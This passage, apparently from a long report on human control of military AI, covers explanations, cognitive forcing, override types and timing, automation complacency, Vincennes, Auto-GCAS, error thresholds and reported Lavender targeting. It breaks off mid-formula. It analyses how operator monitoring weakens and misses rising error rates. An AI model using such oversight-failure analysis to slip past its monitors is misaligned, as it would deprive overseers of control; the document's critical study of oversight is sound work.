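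The evidence suggests that explanations improve people's sense of understanding a system more consistently than they improve actual understanding or trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) discusses explanations that describe what would have changed the output, such as "without the tube, the label would be *crane*". People fairly consistently report that these explanations help them understand, but several studies that tested their understanding could not confirm this. For trust, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which clear and relevant explanations could increase clinicians' trust, while confusing ones had no effect or reduced it.

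Not every study fits this pattern. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations raised people's overall trust scores but not their ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. A mistaken feeling of understanding is itself a risk, because an analyst who thinks they know how the software works has less reason to check it.

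Some explanations do help people catch errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when an AI was wrong. It also reports that people are more likely to question a decision when a visual explanation and a written one conflict. An interface could therefore show explanations from two separate methods and leave any disagreement visible.

### Whether commanders need to follow the reasoning

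In 2025 *War on the Rocks*, an online defence magazine, published two articles with opposing positions on how far armed forces should insist on explanations. Lindelauf and Meerveld, of the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, argued in August that forces should understand how a system works before they field it. Hill and Blair, of the US Army War College and Army Cyber Command, argued in September that the most valuable AI plans may be ones that no commander can understand. Their article does not mention the earlier one.

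Lindelauf and Meerveld base their case on the assumptions built into the software. They give the example of Bayesian optimisation, a method that improves a plan by trial and error. It often assumes that a small change in the inputs produces a small change in the result. This assumption can fail in war, where a bridge can be open one minute and destroyed the next, and an officer who doesn't know about it cannot tell when it has failed. Suppliers often keep their methods secret to protect their business. Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest that systems could stay closed to the market but open to audit by trusted government partners under contract. Armed forces would also need enough experts of their own to understand the audit results.

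Hill and Blair argue that the more creative an AI's plans are, the harder they are to understand. Go masters first dismissed a move by the program AlphaGo as a mistake, but it proved pivotal. In 1863 General Sherman expected Grant's plan to take Vicksburg to fail because it meant marching into enemy territory without a supply line, but it succeeded. A commander who rejected every plan they could not understand would lose the AI's best ideas, and one who demanded an explanation might get a comforting story. Hill and Blair add that questioning the AI takes time, citing a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which leaders slowed their decisions to question the system's logic.

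They propose basing trust on agreement instead. Several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem, and the commander would receive only the plans on which they agreed. If the systems disagreed, a human would investigate. The proposal is modelled on field artillery, where crews fire only when separate calculations of the aim match.

The comparison with Go is weaker than it looks. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself many times and everyone can see afterwards whether a strange move worked. A commander has no comparable record of results for a new kind of campaign, and a strange plan may be brilliant or wrong. Hill and Blair themselves say that Sherman knew and trusted Grant.

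Agreement between systems helps only if they make different mistakes. If three systems are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in 1,000. But if the same decoys or gap in the training data misleads all three, they could be wrong together as often as one time in ten. Finding out whether their errors are independent requires some of the inspection that Lindelauf and Meerveld call for.

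The two positions are partly compatible, because an audit takes place before purchase, while Hill and Blair are concerned with the moment of decision. An army could have engineers examine a planning system for months and still accept that its commander will not understand every plan. They disagree about which danger is worse. Hill and Blair fear losing to an enemy that acts on its AI's advice faster. Lindelauf and Meerveld think this fear leads armed forces to buy systems they don't understand. The dispute hardly arises for the analyst's truck, since a person can look at it. It matters for plans that nobody can verify in advance, where the choice is between forgoing the plan and limiting what it puts at risk.

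### Making the operator check first

When a system explains its answer, people can easily take the explanation as support for that answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes helping people understand the system from getting them to consider the evidence for themselves. Cognitive forcing takes the second approach by making people think before they accept advice.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs in 2021. In one, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then revise it. In another, they saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it, and in the third they had to wait for it to appear. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, though those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This complicates Plummer's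 proposal to judge systems by whether units adopt them, since units might reject the interface that best protects them from over-reliance.

Raees and Papangelis's review supports the idea, though mostly with novices. In 2023 Miller proposed a related design, evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. For the truck, the screen might show the tube as evidence for a launcher and the lack of escort vehicles as evidence against. The experiment described earlier gives this design some support, since people did better after seeing the evidence an AI had gathered without its verdict.

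Requiring analysts to enter their own answer before they see the AI's also has limits. A tired analyst may enter any answer just to see the AI's, and one who has committed to a wrong answer may stick to it despite good advice.

The most obvious drawback of the rule is that it slows analysts down. If an analyst receives 60 alerts an hour and needs 20 seconds to record a first answer to each, the rule takes up 20 minutes of every hour. In the press accounts from Gaza that Marijan discusses, operators spent about 20 seconds in total on each target, so a step of that length would double the time. Commanders who wanted more targets would have a strong motive to switch the step off.

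Designers can reduce the time spent on checks by requiring them only in some cases. Checking only low-confidence cases saves the most effort but misses the software's high-confidence mistakes. Checking every alert that could lead to a strike covers the worst consequences, but adds delay where commanders are likely to resent it most. Checking a random one in ten would take the analyst two minutes an hour. It would catch only a few errors directly, but these would include some high-confidence ones, and the analyst would stay in practice at identifying trucks without help.

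## Giving the operator a way to overrule or stop the system

Zooming in on a "launch tube" and finding a drainpipe helps only if the analyst can then stop the alert or the strike. An override provides a way to do this, but it does not guarantee control. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

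### Four kinds of override

| Control | What the operator can do | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate approval | Permit each action before it starts | The system does not act |
| Veto | Cancel an action during a countdown | The system acts when the countdown ends |
| Abort | Call off a weapon after launch | The weapon carries on to its target |
| Shutdown | Switch off the whole system | The system keeps running, with any faults it has |

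The last column matters because operators get tired, look away and lose their connections. If the analyst leaves the screen for a minute, a system that needs separate approval will hit neither a real launcher nor a fuel tanker it has mistaken for one, whereas a system with a veto will hit both. Separate approval is therefore better where a mistaken strike is worse than a missed one. A veto is better for a ship under missile attack, because doing nothing could sink it. Some air-defence systems have an automatic mode with a veto for this reason, including the American Patriot, whose batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

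An abort depends on a communications link. If the enemy jams the link, the weapon will do whatever its designers chose in advance, such as carrying on, turning away or destroying itself. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow for termination, and jamming makes that requirement hard to meet.

Shutdown is the least selective control because it stops correct outputs as well as wrong ones. An analyst who switches off the detector because of a mistake about one tanker also loses its help in finding launchers, and a crew that switches off its air defences may have nothing else to protect it. Shutting down a control station may also not stop weapons already in flight.

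### Whether there is time to use it

An override can prevent a mistake only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time left before the action is irreversible

Suppose the software sends its alert to an aircraft after a 20-second countdown. The analyst takes 5 seconds to notice the alert, 9 to zoom in and recognise the drainpipe, 4 to decide and 3 to cancel. That is 21 seconds in total, so the alert goes out one second before the analyst can stop it. A 30-second countdown would be long enough for this alert, but if two arrived together, the analyst would need 42 seconds to deal with both. Testers therefore need to time operators in their busiest minutes, because average times will not show these failures.

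Designers can also let the analyst press "hold" before working out what is wrong. The analyst then needs only 8 seconds to notice and act, and can diagnose the problem with the countdown stopped. However, if the target is a real launcher, it may drive away during the hold.

Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, that operators can keep their formal authority while the pace of operations leaves them less time to reflect. In that case, the time available to intervene shrinks, but the time an operator needs stays about the same, because faster software does not make people see or move faster.

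### When corrections do more harm than good

An operator with plenty of time can still make the results worse. Suppose a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs and gets 50 wrong. Operators catch 20 of the 50 errors, but they also reverse 38 of the 950 correct outputs. The number of errors rises from 50 to 68:

50 − 20 + 38 = 68

These operators have some ability to tell right from wrong, since they reverse 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and only 4 per cent of the right ones. But there are 19 times as many right outputs to spoil. An override reduces the number of errors only if

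(share of wrong outputs reversed ÷ share of right outputs reversed) > (number of right outputs ÷ number of wrong outputs)

Here the left-hand side is 10 and the right-hand side is 19. Operators who caught 40 per cent of the errors would improve the results only if they reversed fewer than 20 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 2 per cent. If the system made only 10 errors in 1,000, the left-hand side would have to be above 99.

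However, the total number of errors can be the wrong measure. Suppose operators can cancel strikes but cannot order them. The 20 errors they catch are then mistaken strikes, and the 38 they add are missed launchers. In that case, the override is worth having if a mistaken strike is more than 1.9 times as bad as a missed launcher (38 ÷ 20). Many commanders would accept that ratio, especially if they could look for the launcher again later. If the override is still not worth having, an army can give operators better evidence, or drop the override and rely on error limits set before use.

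### Why monitoring weakens as systems improve

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a task leaves people with work they do badly. They have to watch for rare faults, but even motivated people struggle to concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. They also lose skills they seldom use, yet must take over when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

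Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this kind of complacency in 1993. People supervised an automated engine monitor while also steering and managing fuel in a flight simulation. They detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People whose only task was to watch the monitor did well, which suggests that workload is part of the problem. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues later described a resulting paradox in which people become worse at supervising a system as it improves, so oversight is least dependable for systems that are very good but still make serious mistakes.

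An operator might stop checking a system's outputs when errors are rare. If an analyst receives 60 alerts an hour and 50 in every 1,000 are wrong, there are three errors an hour to find. At 20 seconds a check, finding each one takes under 7 minutes of checking. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, an error appears about every 17 hours, and finding it takes more than five and a half hours of checking. A busy analyst could reasonably decide to spend that time on something else. Annett and Giordano likewise argue that people question military AI less as it proves fast and consistent, although their essay gives no measurements.

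A more reliable system is still safer, even if operators catch a smaller share of its errors. If a system makes 50 errors and operators catch 40 per cent of them, 30 remain, whereas a system that makes one error leaves at most one even if nobody is watching. But an army that wrongly assumed its analysts would still catch 40 per cent of errors, as they did with the older system, might put the new software to more dangerous uses than the software's own accuracy justified.

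### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards them. Rogers had to turn a key before the missiles could launch, which was a form of separate approval. This did not prevent the mistake, because he relied on the crew's incorrect reports.

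The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. A crew member checked the aircraft's identification signal and received a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from another aircraft at the airport, because the equipment did not follow a moving target unless the operator adjusted it by hand. The code never reappeared, but key crew members remained convinced they were tracking an F-14.

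Rogers got permission to fire at 20 nautical miles if the aircraft did not respond to warnings, but he held off when it reached that distance. A crew member then began reporting that the aircraft was losing height, and within about 20 to 30 seconds Rogers decided to fire. He had known about it for about four minutes, but had less than a minute to make the final decision. The missiles left the ship 17 seconds after he turned the key and hit the airliner 21 seconds later.

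That was too little time to resolve every doubt, but it may have been enough to check the altitude. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show it in real time. His air defence adviser had a small readout in front of him that could, but he relied on the crew's reports because, he told investigators, he "had no reason to doubt them."

Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistaken altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it alone had settled the decision. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and he criticised the officer for not looking at the readout. Crowe wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, but he still recommended putting vital information on its large screens and examining a way to show there whether an aircraft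 was ascending or descending.

Investigators never fully explained why the crew reported a descent. The official account suggests "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously make the evidence fit what they expect. But Roberts (1992) reports in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that Rogers later quoted the Navy's medical team as finding it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all make the same error.

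In 1992, Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, proposed a different explanation, involving the numbers that Aegis gave to aircraft. As Cox (2018) recounts it in *The Fog of War*, his history for the US Navy, the computer switched the airliner from track number 4474 to 4131, a number from another American ship, the USS *Sides*. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew correctly answered that it was descending, but they were now describing the jet.

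The two explanations call for different remedies. If stress caused the error, the crew needed a display they could not overlook, or someone whose job was to challenge the reports. If a changed number caused it, the system needed to warn the crew of the change. If the officer had looked up the old number, checking the readout might only have confirmed the mistake. Roberts doubts that anyone will ever know for certain which explanation is right.

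Commander David Carlson of the other ship, the *Sides*, was the officer best placed to correct the mistake. He had concluded from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with Aegis, had a better picture. It did, but its crew was not using what the radar showed.

### A system that takes control from the pilot

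The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) reverses the usual arrangement by overruling the pilot. If it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it levels the wings, pulls up sharply and then hands control back. Pilots fiercely resisted the idea, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air safety investigators. But a warning alone cannot help a pilot who has passed out from the force of a turn, and a disoriented pilot may respond to it wrongly.

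The engineers ranked "do no harm" first among their aims, "do not impede" second and preventing collisions third. To find out what pilots would consider interference, they had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The engineers then calculated the last moment at which the hardest possible climb would still clear the ground. The time between the pilots' limit of comfort and this last moment is called the nuisance budget. If the system acts within it, a pilot in control would normally have pulled up already.

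Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The most important reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its climb was the one they would have made. Two arrowheads on the display moved together as the aircraft neared the point where the system would act, so the pilots could anticipate when it would step in.

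These are good reasons for trust, and most came from design. But Lyons and colleagues also saw a danger of overtrust. A pilot who believes the system will always save them might fly more aggressively, or use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. Interviews with test pilots cannot show how often this happens in ordinary squadrons. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) began following Air Force F-16 pilots over a longer period.

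The system's record gives pilots further reason to trust it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. However, pilots report occasional unwanted climbs. A former member of a test squadron told Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, that the squadron had three in 1,000 flight hours.

The test team at first let pilots override the system at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. A document from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes the engineer Mark Skoog on why the team changed its mind. In some tests, a pilot who overrode the climb for 0.3 seconds lost hundreds of extra feet of altitude, which could cause the crash the system was meant to prevent. Pilots can still cancel an unwanted climb with a switch or turn the system off.

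This success is a poor model for weapons. An enemy can use decoys to fool a weapon system, a problem that doesn't arise when a system steers an aircraft away from the ground. An unnecessary climb also usually does little harm, since the pilot gets the aircraft back a few seconds later, while an unnecessary missile launch may kill people. Letting a machine act when nobody responds is much easier to justify if its action is easy to undo.

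### Who has final authority in an airliner

Airbus and Boeing have long differed on whether pilots should be able to override the flight computers' limits. On modern Airbus airliners, computers normally keep the aircraft within fixed limits, such as a maximum bank angle, however hard the pilot pushes the controls. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls get heavier near such limits, but a pilot who uses enough force can go beyond them.

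The Airbus approach saves time in an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull back as far as the controls allow without judging how much stress the aircraft can withstand. Boeing's approach allows for emergencies that designers did not foresee, in which overstressing the aircraft may be better than hitting something. The two companies' aircraft differ in so many other ways that accident rates cannot show which approach is safer. Both approaches depend on accurate sensors, and Airbus computers drop some limits when they detect that the data are unreliable.

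The Boeing 737 MAX showed that the authority to override a system does not guarantee that operators can regain control. Its MCAS software could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor, and this contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Pilots could stop MCAS with a pair of switches, but Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, and the first crew did not work out what was wrong in time. The second crew used the switches, but then could not turn the hand wheel that adjusts the tail at the speed they were flying.

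### Whether an override earns trust without improving accuracy

People like having some control even when they use it badly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well American high school students had done in a mathematics test. Participants could use their own judgement or a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. They earned more if their predictions were more accurate.

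In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32 per cent chose the model when they could not change its predictions. The share rose to 76 per cent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, and to 73 per cent when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. In the second experiment, the amount of control hardly mattered. Among people who could adjust the model by 10 points, 71 per cent chose it, as did 68 per cent of those who could adjust it by only 2, compared with 47 per cent of those who could not adjust it at all.

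A third experiment let people choose a method after they had tried one and seen their results. These were their average errors with the method they chose:

| Method | Average error (percentile points) |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 points | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own judgement alone | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two methods is too small to be meaningful. People chose their own method in this round, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But when the researchers assigned the methods in the first round, unlimited adjustment also produced significantly worse predictions than the model alone, and limited adjustment produced no improvement. The benefit came from persuading people to use the model instead of their own judgement.

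An override can therefore increase operators' trust in a system without making the system more accurate. This is useful if the software is better than the people using it, as the model was here, but if it is worse, the feeling of control could lead operators to rely on it when they should not. In the third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model also had more confidence in it relative to their confidence in themselves. Afterwards, 30 per cent of them chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not been able to adjust it.

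The experiments are only a rough guide to military decisions. Participants were predicting test scores, and a small adjustment to a score usually does little harm. An analyst cannot adjust the label "launcher" by 2 per cent, because the alert either goes to the commander or does not. The group that could overrule half the model's predictions is the closest equivalent to the analyst's position. That quota would be hard to defend for strikes, since an analyst who had used it up would have to pass on the next tanker mislabelled as a launcher. Dietvorst and colleagues note that larger adjustments may help when people have important information that the model lacks, as an analyst with a new intelligence report might.

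### Whether operators dare to use it

In *The human override that military AI needs before it fails* (2026), an opinion article in The Gilmer Mirror, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky argues that an override requires authority to intervene, enough evidence to judge the situation, and repeated practice under pressure. He suggests exercises in which software labels an ordinary vehicle as hostile, or communications fail just as an operator has to approve an action. Organisers could record how long a team takes to stop the process after spotting the problem, which would test whether operators have enough time to intervene.

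Someone also has to investigate afterwards and change the system, which takes staff. Tsipursky cites a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that only three of the ten authorised posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI division were filled as of February 2026.

The exercises he proposes would also test whether a junior analyst feels able to challenge a superior, and whether operators can report an error "without punishment for slowing the mission". The analyst watching the road has good reason to fear such punishment. They can blame the software if they pass on a wrong label, but if they stop an alert, they may never be able to prove they were right, and the commander will know only that they let a truck go. Even a careful analyst will stop some alerts that turn out to have been correct. If the commander punishes the analyst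 for those, others in the unit will learn not to press the button, even if it works well.

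## Setting error limits and testing the system before use

An analyst who fears punishment for stopping an alert may never use the override, and one who uses it freely may reverse more correct outputs than wrong ones. In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues that armed forces should stop relying mainly on last-minute intervention to prevent errors. He thinks they should decide in advance how many errors of each kind they will accept, and build that balance into the system.

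### The case against the late override

Santoro argues that human approval is least reliable when the stakes are highest, which is also when many people assume it matters most. A supervisor in traffic management can usually see an error, take time to consider it and reverse the decision, but in combat there is little time, the information is incomplete, and nobody can undo a strike.

Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one but offered little else. The van may be harmless or may carry explosives. The soldiers can consider how it is moving, what time it is, how near it is to known threats and whether it is behaving unusually for the area. He argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle put them into a model, contrary to the standard view that only a person on the spot can weigh them.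 If the soldier is instead acting on intuition shaped by stress and tiredness, he adds, that intuition is a poor reason to overrule the system.

The qualification "in principle" matters because a model can use only the information it has been given. A shopkeeper may have told the patrol that morning that the baker has borrowed a white van. A model could use that fact, but nobody has entered it. Santoro limits his claim to operators who are under extreme time pressure and have "no more information than the system itself possesses", and many operators know more. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, for example, people could reject bad plans because they had orders or intelligence reports that the software lacked. The argument is strongest for a drone operator who sees the same video as the software and has seconds to decide.

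Critics also object that every engagement is different, so no training data can prepare software for the next one. Santoro replies that a single person under pressure is unlikely to do better in a situation too new for a model trained on extensive operational data, and that rules set in advance matter most when intuition is most likely to fail.

In this reply, Santoro compares the model with the person but overlooks the option of holding fire. If the system needs separate approval, it does not fire while the operator is puzzled. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, gives every scene a label. People and software also fail on different cases. A soldier who has never seen a wedding convoy of white vans can still notice the flowers. Santoro could answer that engineers can write "hold fire if the scene is unfamiliar" into the rules. That would be a good rule, but software is imperfect at recognising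 unfamiliar scenes. His reply shows that people are not automatically safer in new situations, but it does not show that a preset rule is safer.

### How certain to be before acting

Santoro calls the balance between missed threats and wrongful attacks a matter for doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability. He gives no figures, but decision theory has a standard way to express the choice. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a threat, *C*₁ the cost of a wrongful attack and *C*₂ the cost of a missed threat. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*₁, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *C*₂. Attacking is the better choice only if

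*p* > *C*₁ ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

| How bad a wrongful attack is | Attack only if the probability of a threat is above |
|---|---|
| One-ninth as bad as a missed threat | 10% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Nine times as bad | 90% |
| 99 times as bad | 99% |

A ship's crew might use the first row for an object that is probably debris but could be an incoming missile. Soldiers watching a van in a crowded town would need one of the last two rows.

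The formula leaves out bystanders, whom an attack may kill even if the target is real. If *D* is the expected cost of that harm, the attack is worthwhile only if

*p* > (*C*₁ + *D*) ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

Once *D* is as large as *C*₂, the right-hand side is at least 1, so no degree of certainty about the target can justify the attack.

The soldiers can also look again. Suppose a wrongful attack does 9 units of harm, a missed threat does 1, and a second look does 0.2 and always settles the question. Leaving aside harm to bystanders, the soldiers should attack at once only if the probability that the van is a threat is above about 98 per cent, ignore it below 20 per cent, and look again in between. Without the second look, they should attack above 90 per cent. The threshold for attacking should therefore be stricter when checking does little harm.

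The formula makes an army's values explicit but cannot justify them. A commander who gives little weight to wrongful attacks will get a low threshold even if the arithmetic is correct. The law also limits the choice, because the laws of war presume people to be civilians, as Human Rights Watch (2024) points out in its analysis of Israel's digital targeting tools.

### What a threshold does to the alerts

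Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are threats. Its designers can set a low threshold for flagging an object, so that the software detects 95 per cent of threats but also flags 5 per cent of harmless objects. If they set a high threshold, it detects 80 per cent of threats and flags 1 per cent of harmless objects.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged | 95 | 80 |
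| Threats missed | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless objects flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Total alerts | 590 | 179 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 16% | 45% |

When the software detects 95 per cent of threats, about five in six of its alerts are false, because harmless objects outnumber threats by 99 to 1. Even with the high threshold, most alerts are false. If attacking a harmless object and missing a threat were equally bad, an alert with no other evidence would usually be a reason to look again rather than attack. For nine in ten alerts to be real when the software detects 80 per cent of threats, it could flag no more than about 0.09 per cent of harmless objects.

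The low threshold produces 411 more alerts, of which only 15 are real. If every alert led to an attack, catching those 15 threats would also mean 396 more wrongful attacks. The low threshold would be the better choice only if a missed threat were more than 26 times as bad as a wrongful attack (396 ÷ 15). Fewer alerts also leave more time for each. At 20 seconds per alert, an analyst would need more than three hours to check 590 alerts and about one hour to check 179.

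Designers can decide in advance how much worse a wrongful attack is than a missed threat, but the score required for an attack also depends on how common threats are, as with the rifle-mounted device. If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed threat, that score has to be 81 times as common among threats as among harmless objects where one object in ten is a threat, and 891 times as common where one in 100 is. A score chosen for the front line would therefore be far too low for a city behind it, where threats are rarer. The software can adjust the score, but someone still has to estimate how common threats are, and that person can make the system accept weaker evidence by exaggerating the estimate.

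### Who set the threshold for Israel's Lavender

Most public information about Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, comes from anonymous sources, and the military disputes much of it. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Sources told Abraham that the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for the same characteristics in other people.

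People decided how high a score made someone a target. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham quotes, the head of data science in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said of such a system, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." A senior officer called B. in the article said superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when there were too few, "we attacked at a lower threshold." According to B., the list reached 37,000 people at its peak. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software also began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

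The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. The staff judged 90 per cent of the sample to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

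A *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, describes more varied vetting, with analysts taking between three minutes and five hours to check recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel, a related system for finding tunnels, rockets and other military targets. But the *Post* also reported that standards of proof fell. At the start of the war, the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction dropped from two to one, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any. Another program showed a green light if it estimated that a building was no more than 25 per cent occupied, which was enough to send the target to a commander for a decision. The program counted mobile phones to estimate occupancy, so it missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off.

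The two accounts may describe different units, weeks or stages of the process. The military told the *Post* that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that its tools had made targeting more accurate. Human Rights Watch reports that the military has described a tool like Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The dispute resurfaced in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary named after the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reported a military official's statement that targeting has seven stages and that the film's interviewees had worked only in the first. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* adds that the military does not treat its formula for acceptable civilian harm as automatic approval. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*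 (Ben Kimon, 2026) also reports that the military denied that AI selected targets.

The public evidence does not settle how much review a typical strike received. But if either investigation is broadly right, some of the most important decisions came before anyone looked at a particular name. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says human involvement arguably matters most in choosing the threshold. This supports Santoro's view that the main decision is about the balance of errors. But his remedy has a weakness, because by B.'s account the threshold changed with the demand for targets.

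B.'s defence of the software resembled the case for engineered trust. Everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October 2023, and B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Even if the mechanism is free of grief and anger, the people who choose its threshold still feel them.

### What a 90 per cent result means

If the sample contained 300 people and 270 were correct matches, the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 86 to 93 per cent. This estimate is reasonably precise, but it applies only to the threshold in use when the army took the sample. Suppose a list of 10,000 people is 90 per cent accurate, and a lower threshold adds 5,000 more, of whom 60 per cent are correct matches. The number of wrong names rises from 1,000 to 3,000 and overall accuracy falls to 80 per cent, so the original 90 per cent figure does not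 apply to the longer list.

The result also depends on what counts as correct. One of Abraham's sources asked whether people who help Hamas without a salary, or who used to be members, count as operatives. Another said the training data included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have recorded a civil defence worker as a correct match. People chose either the definition Lavender used or the examples it learned from. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes Lavender as software that finds people who fit a human-made model of a Hamas member, while Human Rights Watch thinks the algorithm probably learned the relevant characteristics from examples.

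Attacking everyone on a list that is 90 per cent accurate implies that a wrongful attack is, on average, no more than nine times as bad as missing a militant, even before counting bystanders. The implied ratio is lower for people just above the threshold, because they are the least certain matches. If one in ten of the 37,000 people on the list was misidentified, there were 3,700 errors. The Lieber Institute at West Point likewise notes that the reported error rate could mean thousands of misidentified civilians.

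A limit on the error rate also lets the total number of errors keep growing as the number of targets rises. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, while the new system produced 100 a day, according to the *Washington Post* investigation. If one target in ten were wrong under both methods, mistakes would rise from five a year to ten a day. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a critical essay in +972 Magazine, makes the related point that "accuracy is not the same as restraint." An army that wanted to limit harm would need to limit the total number of errors as well as the rate.

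Setting an error limit in advance also means accepting the errors that fall within it. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, researchers interviewed for *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), argue that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Defenders of preset limits can reply that officers working without AI also make mistakes, and that their error rate is not published. That is a fair answer if an army compares the two error rates and uses the method with the lower one, but a known error rate does not make an attack lawful when there is time to check the individual case.

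Engineers can make a threshold harder to change. The software could block any threshold below the lowest score that testers had examined, record who changed the setting, and require a new sample after each change. These measures would stop an officer from quietly lowering the threshold when the list is short, but a high command determined to have a longer list could order a new version of the software.

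### Operators as monitors

Santoro would still have people oversee the system in battle, but they would not judge individual targets. They would use software tools to look for signs that the whole system was failing, such as strange outputs or a pattern of attacks that drifted from what its designers expected. He sees this as consistent with Directive 3000.09, which does not say at what point people must exercise their judgement.

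This gives operators a more manageable job than approving every attack in seconds, but patterns take time to appear. Suppose tests found that 1 per cent of a system's attacks were wrongful, and a new enemy tactic raises this to 5 per cent. Operators halt the system if they find three or more wrongful attacks in a batch of 50. This rule would halt a system that was still performing as tested in only about 1 per cent of batches, but it would miss the rise to 5 per cent in more than half of them. It would also work only if someone established soon afterwards which attacks were wrongful, and people would already have died in those attacks.

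Operators can notice some problems without knowing what each target really is. If the software in the earlier example suddenly produced 590 alerts per 10,000 objects instead of 179, they would know within hours that the battlefield had changed or that someone had lowered the threshold. A count of alerts would not reveal decoys that replaced real launchers one for one. Monitoring can therefore limit how long a fault lasts, but it cannot replace checking individual targets when there is time.

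### What a clean test can rule out

If operators cannot catch most mistakes as they happen, more depends on what testers find beforehand. Suppose a system completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *f*, the chance of that result would be

(1 − *f*)³⁰⁰

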